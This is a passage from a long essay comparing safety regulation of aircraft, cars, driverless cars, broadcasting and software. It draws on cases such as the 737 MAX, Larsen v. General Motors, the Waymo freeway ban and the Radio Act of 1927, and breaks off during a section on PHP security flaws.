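The maker's own employees do much of this checking. The 1926 Act allowed the government to accept their reports, and the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) traces the use of private inspectors to at least 1927. The FAA cannot easily hire enough engineers who know a new design as well as its designers do. Under the 2005 programme, a company can run and pay a whole unit of employees who act for the FAA. AVweb, citing Congress's auditors, put the makers' share of certification work at more than 90%.

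Boeing's 737 received its first certificate in 1967. The MAX was the 12th version derived from that plane, so in March 2017 the FAA approved it by amending the old certificate. The MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings led the software to force down the noses of two airliners, and the pilots could not regain control. The crashes killed 346 people.

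Boeing had not classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as catastrophic, so the rule against relying on a single sensor did not apply. Federal guidelines were based on pilots responding within four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten and described the result as "catastrophic", but Boeing withheld this from the FAA, according to the House Transportation Committee (2020). In 2016 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA had raised concerns within the company about MCAS activating repeatedly but did not pass them on to the agency, Business Jet Traveler reports.

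Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, treats this as evidence that the regulations were flawed. It also accuses Boeing of gaining undue influence over the FAA.

According to Shavell's factors, liability alone should have made Boeing careful. The company could pay damages for a crash, everybody would know who had built the plane, and the victims' families would certainly sue. But like Massengill with its elixir, Boeing seems to have underestimated the danger. A regulator can correct that mistake only by judging the danger for itself, and the FAA had left much of that judgment to Boeing.

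Congress had been pushing for more delegation, and a law passed in October 2018, weeks before the first crash, told the FAA to make full use of it. Congress kept delegation after the crashes. However, it repealed two of that law's main provisions for speeding up certification and made it illegal to put undue pressure on employees who act for the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

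The FAA could also have grounded the MAX after the first crash. It estimated at the time that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when most other countries already had, and kept them on the ground for 20 months.

### Drivers before cars

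Early car law mostly regulated drivers. Massachusetts and Missouri began requiring driving licences in 1903, while South Dakota did not do so until 1954. Many early licences involved no test.

Drivers who injured someone often could not pay damages. Massachusetts made car owners buy liability insurance from 1927, Britain did the same in 1930, and New York followed in 1956. Compulsory insurance addresses this problem because the insurer has the money to pay victims and can charge more to drivers who crash. It put little pressure on carmakers, whom few people blamed for crashes.

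For a long time the courts also protected manufacturers. In most cases a manufacturer owed a duty of care only to its direct buyer, which for a car was usually the dealer. Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it properly. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that the manufacturer of a product that would be dangerous if badly made owed a duty of care to the people it could expect to use the product. Other states gradually adopted the rule.

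An injured driver still had to prove negligence, and carmakers used their standard contracts to limit what they owed. In 1960 the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce one of these contracts after the steering failed on a Plymouth that was less than two weeks old. In 1963, in a case about a power tool, California's highest court made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products.

These cases concerned products that broke. Many more people died in crashes caused by someone's driving, when a car that had not malfunctioned crushed or impaled them. In 1966 a federal appeals court ruled in *Evans v. General Motors* that the company had no duty to design its cars to protect people in collisions, because collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose.

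Another appeals court disagreed two years later. Erling Larsen had been driving a Chevrolet Corvair with a rigid steering shaft that began in front of the front tyres. In a head-on collision, the shaft drove the steering wheel back into his head. The court held in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968) that carmakers can foresee collisions and must take reasonable care to limit the injuries. The maker would owe damages only for the extra harm its design caused. Courts in nearly every state eventually adopted this reasoning, but Congress had already intervened by then.

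### The 1966 Safety Act

About 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads by the mid-1960s. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that carmakers knew how to make crashes less deadly and chose not to. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously in September 1966.

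The Act required a new agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to write safety standards for all new vehicles. Under the Act's self-certification rules, the maker does its own testing and attaches a compliance label to each car. NHTSA later buys some cars from dealers and tests them. If a model fails, the maker has to recall it and may face a fine.

The agency could also order recalls of cars with safety defects, even if the cars met every standard. Mashaw and Harfst describe this power as almost an afterthought in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*. The Act's main purpose was to force carmakers to develop safety technology they would not otherwise have pursued.

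A Senate report at the time estimated that one in six Americans worked in making, supplying or servicing cars. An approval system would have let officials hold up a new model while factories stood idle. Huber's theory fits this case well, because an industry of that size could defend itself and its customers would have noticed a delay.

### From standards to recalls

Mashaw and Harfst, two lawyers who have studied NHTSA since the 1980s, found that the agency set most of its important standards before 1974. NHTSA and its predecessors issued an average of 49 final rule documents a year from 1967 to 1976, and the average fell to 19 over the next decade. Meanwhile, recalls grew from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80.

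They attribute the shift mainly to the courts. Carmakers could challenge a standard before it took effect, and NHTSA lost six of the ten challenges that courts decided between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted evidence that a technology worked in practice, but the agency was trying to require ones that hardly any cars had yet. In 1972 a court threw out most of NHTSA's first rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the crash-test method was not objective enough.

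That decision left one option, a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it. Supporters estimated that it could save 10,000 lives a year, but in 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring it and banned seat-belt buzzers that lasted longer than eight seconds.

The same courts made recalls easy for NHTSA, which could prove a defect by showing that more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed. It did not have to explain why they failed or point to an injury. The 1974 law that banned the seat-belt device also strengthened the agency's recall powers and made repairs free for owners. From the mid-1970s the White House required cost-benefit reviews of standards but not of recalls.

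Recalls have a limited effect on safety because most crashes are not caused by vehicle faults. In a federal survey of 5,471 crashes, published in 2008, investigators attributed only 130 to the condition of the vehicle, including worn tyres and poor maintenance. One econometric study did find that recalling a model reduced its accidents by about a tenth, but a recall cannot add an airbag to a car designed without one.

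Coglianese, a law professor, disputed this account before a Senate subcommittee in 2013. He argued that NHTSA had kept issuing many rules, and that recalls had not risen after the agency lost court cases over standards or won cases over recalls. Mashaw and Harfst reply that the later rules did little. Seven standards that originated by the early 1970s accounted for 97.5% of the lives that NHTSA credited its standards with saving in 2002. When the agency returned to writing major rules around 2000, it mostly required equipment that makers were already installing. This evidence supports their claim that the agency retreated from ambitious standards, but it doesn't show how much of the retreat the courts caused.

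Mashaw and Harfst conclude that American legal culture distrusts rules imposed before harm occurs but accepts remedies afterwards. Aircraft certification is an exception that has survived in the same culture since 1926. This may be because a carmaker that sues over a proposed standard can keep selling its existing cars if it wins, while an aircraft maker that sues the FAA still has no certificate and cannot deliver airliners during the case.

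### Suing over a car that met the standards

The 1966 Act bars states from setting standards that differ from federal ones for the same aspect of a car's performance. It also says that meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law. The Supreme Court has had to reconcile these clauses twice.

Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda into a tree in 1992. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she sued Honda for not installing one. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court ruled against her by 5 votes to 4. The federal standard had required airbags or other automatic protection in only some 1987 cars, because the government wanted makers to try different devices and introduce them gradually. A state rule that every such car needed an airbag would have defeated that plan.

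*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) concerned a woman who died in a minivan seat that had only a lap belt. Relatives wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived the crash. Federal rules allowed makers to fit either type in that seat, but every justice who took part agreed that her family could sue. The government had allowed lap belts there because it doubted that shoulder belts were worth the extra cost, not because it wanted a mix of belt types.

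A carmaker can therefore usually be sued over a design that meets the standards, unless the lawsuit would undermine something the regulator was deliberately trying to achieve. Carmakers get less protection than *Riegel* gives the maker of an approved medical device, which fits the looser control over cars, since no official has approved the car's design.

### European type approval

European governments began approving cars much earlier. A French decree of 1899 required the state's mining engineers, who already inspected steam boilers, to check each type of car. France had only a few thousand cars then, so the timing fits Huber's theory. The decree also shows that governments can require approval for cars.

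The European Community began harmonising national approval systems in 1970, and by the late 1990s nearly every new car needed European approval. A maker applies to the authority of any one member state. An approved laboratory tests sample vehicles, and the authority reviews the results and checks that the factory can produce matching copies. The maker can then sell the model throughout the European Union. The maker issues a certificate with each car stating that it matches the approved type.

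The maker can choose which country's authority to use, and it pays for the tests. This gives testers a reason to be lenient, as the 1838 law did for steamboat inspectors, who were paid by the boats' owners. The weakness became a scandal in 2015, when American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed about 11 million diesel cars to reduce their emissions only during official tests. European authorities had approved these cars.

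The American government had also approved these cars. It does not approve a car's safety before sale, but the EPA must certify each model's emissions. Neither system caught the cheating in advance. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by measuring cars on the road.

American owners could sell their cars back to Volkswagen and receive at least $5,100 each in compensation, under a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion for fewer than 500,000 cars. German consumers did not get a group settlement until 2020, and it paid them about €1,350 to €6,250 each. The EU has since given the European Commission power to test cars already on sale, order recalls and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

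### Did the different laws produce different results?

Americans are more than twice as likely as people in the EU to die on the road. Differences in speed, distance driven, drink-driving, seat-belt use and vehicle size probably matter far more than self-certification. Canada also uses self-certification, with standards close to the American ones, and its death rate is much nearer to Europe's.

A better comparison is how badly people are hurt once a crash has occurred. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan and colleagues matched detailed crash records from America and Europe. For a typical set of American frontal and side crashes, they estimated that 3.5% of occupants would be killed or seriously injured in American cars and 2.3% in European ones. European cars did worse in rollovers, with an estimate of 12.8% against 7.1% for American cars. Carmakers had funded the work hoping to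 show that the two sets of cars were equally safe, so they had no reason to want this result. The estimates are uncertain, and the differences may reflect the content of the standards and the makers' choices as well as the method of approval. They are not evidence that European approval makes cars safer in every type of crash.

The effect of the American standards is hard to measure. NHTSA estimated that safety technology saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002. In that time, deaths of vehicle occupants fell from 4.61 to 1.25 per 100 million miles, and the agency estimated that they would have fallen to 2.18 without the technology. By that estimate, the technology accounts for a little over a quarter of the decline. Carmakers had also introduced every car technology on NHTSA's list before it became compulsory, and most were in at least half of new cars by then. Some of the credit therefore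 belongs to competition, or to fear of lawsuits after *Larsen*.

Airliners are far safer than cars per mile, partly because of type certification and partly because airlines have professional crews, strict maintenance and air traffic control. Small private planes also need type certification, but they have about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours of flight, which makes them several times as dangerous as cars per mile.

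Home-built planes in the United States do not need a type certificate. The National Transportation Safety Board found that such planes made up nearly 10% of the private fleet in 2011 and had 21% of its fatal accidents. This suggests that certification helps, although amateurs also build less consistently than factories, and pilots often crash while getting used to an unfamiliar plane.

*Will There Be a Plane in Every Garage?*, a 1945 discussion pamphlet from the American Historical Association, asked whether makers of private planes should decide for themselves if their planes were airworthy. Since 2004 the FAA has allowed this for light-sport aircraft, whose makers declare that their aircraft meet standards written with the industry. American law can evidently treat small enough aircraft the way it treats cars.

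### Driverless cars

In American road safety law, the federal government traditionally regulates the car and the states license the driver. Driverless cars don't fit this division because the driver is software inside the car. California has extended its control over drivers into something close to an approval system for these cars.

A company needs permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to deploy them. Under rules approved in April 2026, light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. The permits apply only in particular areas. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

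The required 50,000 miles of testing can reveal a bad system but are too few to show that a good one is safer than a human driver. At the 2002 American rate of 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average one death in every 1,600 tests of that length. Most of the evidence about rare crashes has to come after deployment, so the power to change or withdraw a permit matters at least as much as the decision to grant it.

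The DMV used that power against Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, in October 2023. Another car had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco, and the Cruise car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented information about them. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

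| | Before deployment | If the cars prove dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| California | The company needs permits for testing and then for deployment | The DMV can restrict, suspend or withdraw a permit until the company shows it has fixed the problem |
| US federal rules | The maker certifies that the car meets the standards; nobody approves the driving software | NHTSA can seek a recall, but has to show a defect if the maker resists |
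| European Union | A national authority approves the automated driving system | The authority can restrict or withdraw its approval |

As of late 2026, no federal standard sets how well driving software must perform. Makers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and a car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from standards written for human drivers. Some states require little more. Arizona, for example, mostly relies on companies' statements that their cars can obey traffic law.

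The EU adopted rules for approving fully automated driving systems in 2022. The approval authority audits how the maker manages safety, examines its evidence and has the system tested on tracks and public roads. The rules originally limited each maker to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year, and each country still decides where the cars may operate. Europe extended its existing approval system to cover software, but the United States had no such federal system.

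### The Waymo order

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. It paused its freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars were driving into construction zones. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, and it later resumed service (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

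On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order restricts Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

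According to Waymo, the incident on Highway 101 caused no collisions or injuries. If so, nobody had damages to sue for. If a car had killed a road worker, the family might have waited years for compensation while other Waymo cars kept using the freeways. Courts can sometimes order a company to stop a dangerous practice, but only if a plaintiff sues and proves the danger. The DMV acted on a pattern of near misses within six days of the latest ones, and it restricted the cars only on the kind of road where the near misses had happened.

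The order also shifted the burden of proof to Waymo. After the recall, the company made its own changes and went back to the freeways. Now it has to prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it may return (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV has set no deadline for its decision. Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority.

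The ban may cause deaths if it sends passengers back to human drivers. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human-driven cars, though that figure covers all its driverless miles, not just those on freeways. If the advantage holds on freeways, some people will be hurt in human-driven cars because of the ban, without knowing that it was the reason.

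## Broadcasting

Since 1927, radio stations in the United States have needed a licence that officials can refuse, even though stations rarely injure anyone. The reason is that stations can interfere with each other. If two stations in the same city use the same frequency, listeners hear both programmes at once, or a whistle where the signals mix. The interference is immediate and affects every listener in range of both stations.

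Station licences were mainly a way of sharing out a limited resource, whereas drug and pesticide approval was meant to keep harmful products off the market. Even a perfectly built transmitter can ruin another station's broadcasts, so somebody has to decide who may use each frequency, where and when. Testing the transmitter cannot settle that. Steamboat inspectors, by contrast, could judge a boiler by itself, because a weak boiler was dangerous wherever the boat went.

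No listener would sue over an evening of radio interference, but a station that lost its audience to interference might, if the law gave it a right to its frequency.

### The Radio Act of 1912

Radio began as a way of sending telegraph messages without wires. In August 1912, four months after the *Titanic* sank, Congress required radio operators to get a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. The law gave distress signals priority over all other messages and reserved a range of wavelengths for the government. But the Secretary could not refuse a qualified American applicant. The House committee behind the bill said licensing provided for "an enumeration of the wireless stations" and compared it to the register of merchant ships.

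Regular broadcasting began in November 1920. The number of stations grew from 28 at the end of 1921 to 576 a year later, according to *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990). At first the Commerce Department put nearly all of them on one frequency, so neighbouring stations had to take turns.

Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, tried to control the crowding by refusing licences. He refused one to Intercity Radio, which sent wireless telegrams between New York and other cities, saying he could find no wavelength on which it would not interfere with other stations. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), a federal appeals court ordered him to issue the licence and assign a wavelength, but let him judge which one was likely to cause the least interference.

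Hoover then opened about 70 channels to broadcasters. When those filled up, he stopped processing applications, despite the ruling. A newcomer could still get on the air by buying an existing station, because the department transferred the licence to the buyer. When the Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a licence in 1926, the department replied that every frequency was taken. A witness told Congress that buying a station would have cost the federation $250,000. That September the telephone company AT&T sold its New York station to the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) for $1 million, of which $800,000 was for the frequency, even though nobody legally owned the frequencies.

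### Zenith and the crowded airwaves

Zenith, a maker of radio sets, had a licence to broadcast near Chicago for two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only when General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. In December 1925 it began broadcasting at other times and on a wavelength the department had not assigned to it, and the government prosecuted.

The judge in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926) found for the company, ruling that Congress had written its own regulations into the 1912 Act and had given Secretary Hoover no power to add more. Even if the Act did let Hoover divide time between Zenith and General Electric, the judge reasoned, it gave him no "test or standard" for doing so, and a court could not convict anybody under so unclear a law.

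Hoover had grounds for an appeal because *Intercity* had let him choose wavelengths, but he asked the Justice Department for its opinion instead. In July 1926 the acting attorney general advised that Hoover could not assign frequencies, hours or power. A station still needed a licence, but the government had to give it one, and the station could then choose all three itself.

By December about 75 new stations had started and a similar number had changed wavelength, according to a magazine report that Hazlett quotes. Listeners heard their favourite programmes through "squeals, whistles, or jumbled words". Hazlett suspects that Hoover let the confusion grow to force Congress to act. Hoover had wanted a new law since at least 1922. He had held four annual conferences with the industry, but held none in 1926. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to explain otherwise why Hoover did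 not appeal.

### Tribune v. Oak Leaves

Meanwhile a court in Chicago had begun to deal with interference without any new statute. The *Chicago Tribune* owned the station WGN and printed the station's schedule daily to help sell the newspaper. In September 1926 a rival station moved close to WGN's frequency of 990 kilohertz. The *Tribune* sued, saying that stations within 100 miles of each other had to be at least 50 kilohertz apart.

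The defendants in *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station* replied that 40 kilohertz was enough and that any remaining noise came from listeners' poor receivers. They also argued that nobody could own a wavelength and that the 1912 Act preempted state courts' authority.

Judge Francis Wilson compared a frequency to a trade name. Nobody owns a word at first, but a business that teaches the public to associate the word with its goods can stop others from using it. WGN had spent money on programmes and taught listeners where on the dial to find them. Wilson also drew on the law of water rights and concluded that "priority of time creates a superiority in right". In November he told the rival to stay at least 50 kilohertz away until a final hearing.

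Liability would have made the rival pay for WGN's past losses, while Wilson's order prevented future ones. The order required a station willing to sue, but no licensing agency. It also suggests that a court could handle the engineering, because the expert commission that Congress set up the following year chose the same 50-kilohertz separation for stations in large cities.

If other judges had followed Wilson's ruling, newer stations would have had to share time, buy out an older station or close. The broadcasting band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilohertz, which left room for 20 stations in one city if they were 50 kilohertz apart, and Chicago had more than 40.

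It is uncertain whether other courts would have followed the judge's decision. His order was temporary and came from one county's trial court, while radio signals cross state lines. But other stations quickly filed similar claims, and the Commerce Department's chief lawyer thought a higher court would protect broadcasters in the same way.

### The Radio Act of 1927

Three weeks after Wilson's decision, Congress passed a resolution that limited broadcasting licences to 90 days. It also required applicants to give a waiver of "any right or of any claim to any right" to a wavelength before they could receive a licence.

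The Radio Act followed in February 1927. It allowed "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof", according to the text in the U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*. A new Federal Radio Commission assigned each station's frequency, power and hours. It was required to grant a licence if doing so would serve the "public convenience, interest, or necessity", which gave officials the standard that the judge in *Zenith* had found missing. Applicants now had to persuade the Commission, and they could not broadcast until it granted them a licence.

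The standard was loose enough to cover what a station broadcast as well as its frequency. John Brinkley used his Kansas station to prescribe his own medicines to listeners he had never examined, and in 1930 the Commission refused to renew the station's licence. Although the Act banned censorship, the courts upheld the refusal, ruling that the Commission could consider a station's past conduct. Brinkley's broadcasts were dangerous, but Congress had not passed the Act to prevent such dangers.

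The Act covered existing stations too, which seems to contradict Huber's view that established businesses can fight off approval requirements. But the largest broadcasters, like the aircraft makers, had asked for licensing, and they benefited from it. The Commission sent stations back to the frequencies they had used before the confusion. Between two otherwise equal stations, it favoured the one with the longer record of continuous service. Small and irregular broadcasters lost out, and the number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933.

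### Scarcity and Coase's reply

The Supreme Court explains licensing by saying that there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants one. In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the national networks challenged limits that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had set on their contracts with local stations. The FCC had replaced the Radio Commission in 1934. Writing for the Court, Justice Felix Frankfurter upheld the rules and compared radio regulation to traffic control.

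*Red Lion v. FCC* (1969) concerned a Pennsylvania station that had broadcast an attack on a writer and refused him free time to reply. The Supreme Court held that the FCC could require the station to give him the time. It reasoned that if 100 people want to broadcast and there are only 10 frequencies, those who get one have no right to keep everybody else's views off the air.

The economist Ronald Coase had attacked the scarcity argument ten years earlier, in an article on the FCC. He pointed out that nearly everything people use is scarce, including land. Growing wheat and parking cars on the same field at the same time would also end in chaos. Usually, somebody owns the field and anyone else who wants to use it pays the owner. Leo Herzel, a law student, had proposed selling frequencies in 1951, and Coase had come across his article by 1956, according to Medema (2021).

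Coase thought the trouble in 1926 arose because nobody owned the frequencies. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) quotes his view that prices could determine whether a frequency should go to a broadcaster, the police, a taxi firm or an oil company.

Who owns a frequency at first may have little effect on who ends up using it. Suppose one station would earn $30,000 a year from the frequency and another would earn $50,000. If the first station owns it, the second can offer $40,000 a year, and both will be better off. If the second owns it, the first will not offer enough to buy it. The second station ends up on the air in both cases, provided bargaining costs little. Coase first set out this idea in the article on the FCC, and it became known as the Coase theorem. Two Washington stations that shared a wavelength had already made such a trade in the 1920s, when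 one bought the other's airtime.

Coase concluded that Congress had chosen licensing by mistake, because nobody had seriously considered using prices.

### Did Congress make a mistake?

Hazlett agrees with Coase about the economics but not about the history. In 1926, before the airwaves became chaotic, officials told Congress that stations were being bought and sold, and senators objected to the sales. Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the Act, said that chaos would be "righted as a matter of business" and that he cared more about public control. Lawmakers evidently understood that private rights could prevent interference.

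Hazlett argues that politicians rejected private rights because licensing benefited both them and the leading stations. Politicians gained influence over a powerful new medium, and the stations got free licences and protection from newcomers. His best evidence is that both the industry and the Radio Commission opposed widening the band, the obvious remedy if frequencies were scarce. The industry's 1925 conference voted against extending it to 2,000 kilohertz, which would have enlarged it by about half. The Commission also refused to widen it, in one of its first decisions. It said that listeners would be inconvenienced by needing new sets to hear the extra stations, although those who did not want the stations could have kept their old sets.

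Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, accept that Congress knew it could leave frequencies to a market but think it had a respectable reason not to. Lawmakers feared that a few owners would buy up the stations and control political debate. Representative Luther Johnson warned in 1926 that American politics would be "largely at the mercy" of whoever ran the stations. Moss and Fein compare a market in frequencies to a market in votes, which would be efficient in Coase's sense because votes would go to whoever valued them most, but would ruin elections.

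The Act contains some support for this, because it included two rules that the industry would not have written for itself. It barred foreigners from holding licences, which reduced the number of possible buyers and so made stations less valuable to their owners. It also let the government take licences away from monopolists.

The timing also weakens Hazlett's claim that *Oak Leaves* spurred Congress to act. The economist Charlotte Twight argued that Congress had begun moving towards a law months before the ruling. Moss and Fein quote a hearing from January 1926 at which a senator had already proposed making stations give up any claim to own their wavelengths. The ruling may have made Congress hurry, but the objection to private ownership came before it.

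By the end, licensing was not the industry's first choice. According to Hoover, many broadcasters were demanding permanent private rights to their channels. After the *Oak Leaves* decision, they hoped to get these rights from the courts, with no duty to serve the public interest, but they had to settle for temporary licences.

The results fit Hazlett's account better than Moss and Fein's. After Congress passed a law meant to keep many voices on the air, a few national networks came to dominate broadcasting, and Moss and Fein concede that the regulators favoured commercial stations. They reply that the networks, though bland, did not tyrannise political debate. But Congress could see what the Commission was doing when it re-enacted the 1927 Act in full in 1934. Hazlett (2014), a sequel to the 1990 article, treats the re-enactment as key evidence of what Congress had intended. The Senate also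 rejected a proposal to reserve a quarter of broadcasting capacity for non-profit stations.

Fear of monopoly seems to explain why Congress refused to let anybody own a frequency. The incumbents' influence better explains why the band stayed narrow and who got the best frequencies. Congress could have addressed the fear of monopoly without licensing in the public interest, by creating private rights to frequencies and limiting how many one company could hold.

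### Why newspapers need no licence

Newspapers influenced politics at least as much as radio did in the 1920s, but the First Amendment prevents the government from deciding who may publish one. Coase thought the FCC was treating broadcasters in a way everybody would reject for the press. Johnson had already told Congress in 1926 why radio was different. If a trust bought every newspaper in the country, its opponents could start new ones, but if it bought the radio stations, there might be no frequencies left.

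The Supreme Court has kept to this distinction. Five years after *Red Lion*, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had attacked. It had upheld much the same duty for radio because frequencies were scarce. The law's defenders pointed out that many cities had only one daily newspaper because starting another cost too much. The Court acknowledged the problem but did not think it justified the law.

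The argument for regulating broadcasters weakens as technology creates more channels. The FCC cited the growth of other media when it stopped enforcing most of its fairness rules in 1987, though stations still need licences.

### What the auctions show

For decades the FCC gave broadcasting licences away. When several applicants wanted the same one, it held hearings to decide which would serve the public best. The winner could later sell the station, and the licence with it, at a large profit. Hazlett cites an estimate that the licences of 492 television stations were worth about $17 billion in 1975, measured in 1985 prices.

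Congress allowed lotteries for some licences in 1981 and auctions in 1993, but it left radio and television stations out of the auctions, as Hazlett notes in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*. Congress extended auctions to most new commercial stations in 1997. That year the FCC's chairman, Reed Hundt, credited Coase while defending auctions before Congress.

FCC auctions have since raised more than $230 billion, mostly from mobile phone companies. A single sale in 2021 raised $81 billion. In an auction that ended in 2017, 175 television stations collected about $10 billion for giving up frequencies that the government had originally given out for free.

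Coase was therefore right that companies could bid for frequencies without causing chaos. The auctions also separate two jobs that the 1927 Act had combined. The FCC still decides how to divide the spectrum and how much power each user may transmit, to prevent interference. Bidding determines who gets each licence, so officials no longer compare the applicants' merits.

But auction winners buy licences, not ownership of the frequencies. The FCC sets conditions on the licences, which expire unless it renews them. It also reviews deals that would give one company too much of the spectrum in an area. Auctions don't resolve the concern about political power either, because most of the frequencies sold carry phone calls and data, and phone companies earn money by carrying their customers' messages rather than by choosing what an audience hears, as broadcasters do.

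### Approval for radio devices

Licensing each operator is practical for a few thousand stations but not for hundreds of millions of phones and Wi-Fi routers, so the government regulates the devices instead. The 1927 Act already let the Commission regulate the apparatus that stations used. In 1968 Congress gave the FCC power over the manufacture and sale of devices that could cause interference.

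A company that wants to sell a new phone or router in the United States must first have an accredited laboratory test a sample. The laboratory checks that the device stays within its permitted frequencies and power and, for a phone, that it does not expose the user to too much radio energy. A private certification body that the FCC recognises then approves the model, which makes this a form of type approval. Computers and other devices that emit radio waves only as a by-product usually need only self-certification.

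Because the router has approval, its owner can use it without a licence. Lawsuits would work badly here because neighbours would struggle to find which of the hundreds of devices in an apartment building was spoiling their reception, and none of them would lose enough to make suing worthwhile. Shavell's reasoning about victims who never sue fits these devices better than it fits the dispute between two Chicago stations, which knew who was interfering with whom.

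The European Union is stricter than the United States about cars but less strict about radio devices. It replaced national type approval for most radio equipment in 2000, and a phone maker that follows the official European standards can usually declare its own phones compliant.

The FCC has also used its power over devices to address what it considered threats to national security. In November 2022 it stopped approving new telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, so they could no longer legally sell new models of that equipment in the United States, even if the models caused no interference.

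## Software

Most software can be released without a regulator's approval, and people who lose money when it fails can seldom recover it from the author. Early programs mostly did office work, where a mistake meant a wrong invoice, so Congress had little reason to look at them. Huber's theory might still have predicted an approval requirement, since the industry was small when the technology was new.

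### Why few people can sue

The licence terms that come with a program usually form a contract between the software company and its customer. These are private terms of use, unlike the official licences that pilots and radio stations need. American sales law gives buyers an implied warranty that goods are fit for ordinary use, but a seller can cancel it with words such as "as is" and can also cap the damages it would owe.

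In 1993 M. A. Mortenson, a construction company, used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. A bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court enforced the licence terms, which limited Mortenson's recovery to the price of the software, even though Mortenson said it had never seen them.

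People who have no contract with the maker face a different obstacle, the economic loss rule. Under this rule, courts generally refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence and strict liability cases. If faulty software makes a crane drop a beam on a parked car, the car's owner can sue, but if it stops the crane for a week, the shops waiting to move into the building cannot sue over the delay. Judges reason that businesses can agree by contract who bears such losses, and that one mistake may cost so many people money that liability would have no obvious limit. The rule covers a large share of software failures, since most cost people money or time without injuring anybody.

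Strict liability would free victims from having to prove carelessness, but it applies to products, and courts have doubted whether software is one. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court held that the information in a book is not a product. Earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them much like a compass, and the judges in *Winter* remarked that software might be a product too, like the charts. Courts still disagree. In 2023, one judge in California ruled that social media platforms were not products, while another assessed their features individually and decided that some were.

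Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 provides that an online service is not the publisher of what somebody else posts. A person defamed on a forum can therefore sue whoever wrote the message, but usually not the forum. Congress passed the provision in response to a New York court ruling that held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's message accusing a brokerage firm of fraud, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Section 230 does not protect a company whose own code crashes a computer or leaks a password.

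### The PHP flaws

PHP is a free programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let a stranger take control of a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains both. In the first flaw, if a visitor's request used up the available memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. In the second, PHP could keep using memory that belonged to a previous visitor's request after certain fatal errors.

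The flaws were a decade old, according to Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). Government websites across Europe went offline while their operators hurried to install the fixes, and the web security company Cloudflare reported millions of hacking attempts.

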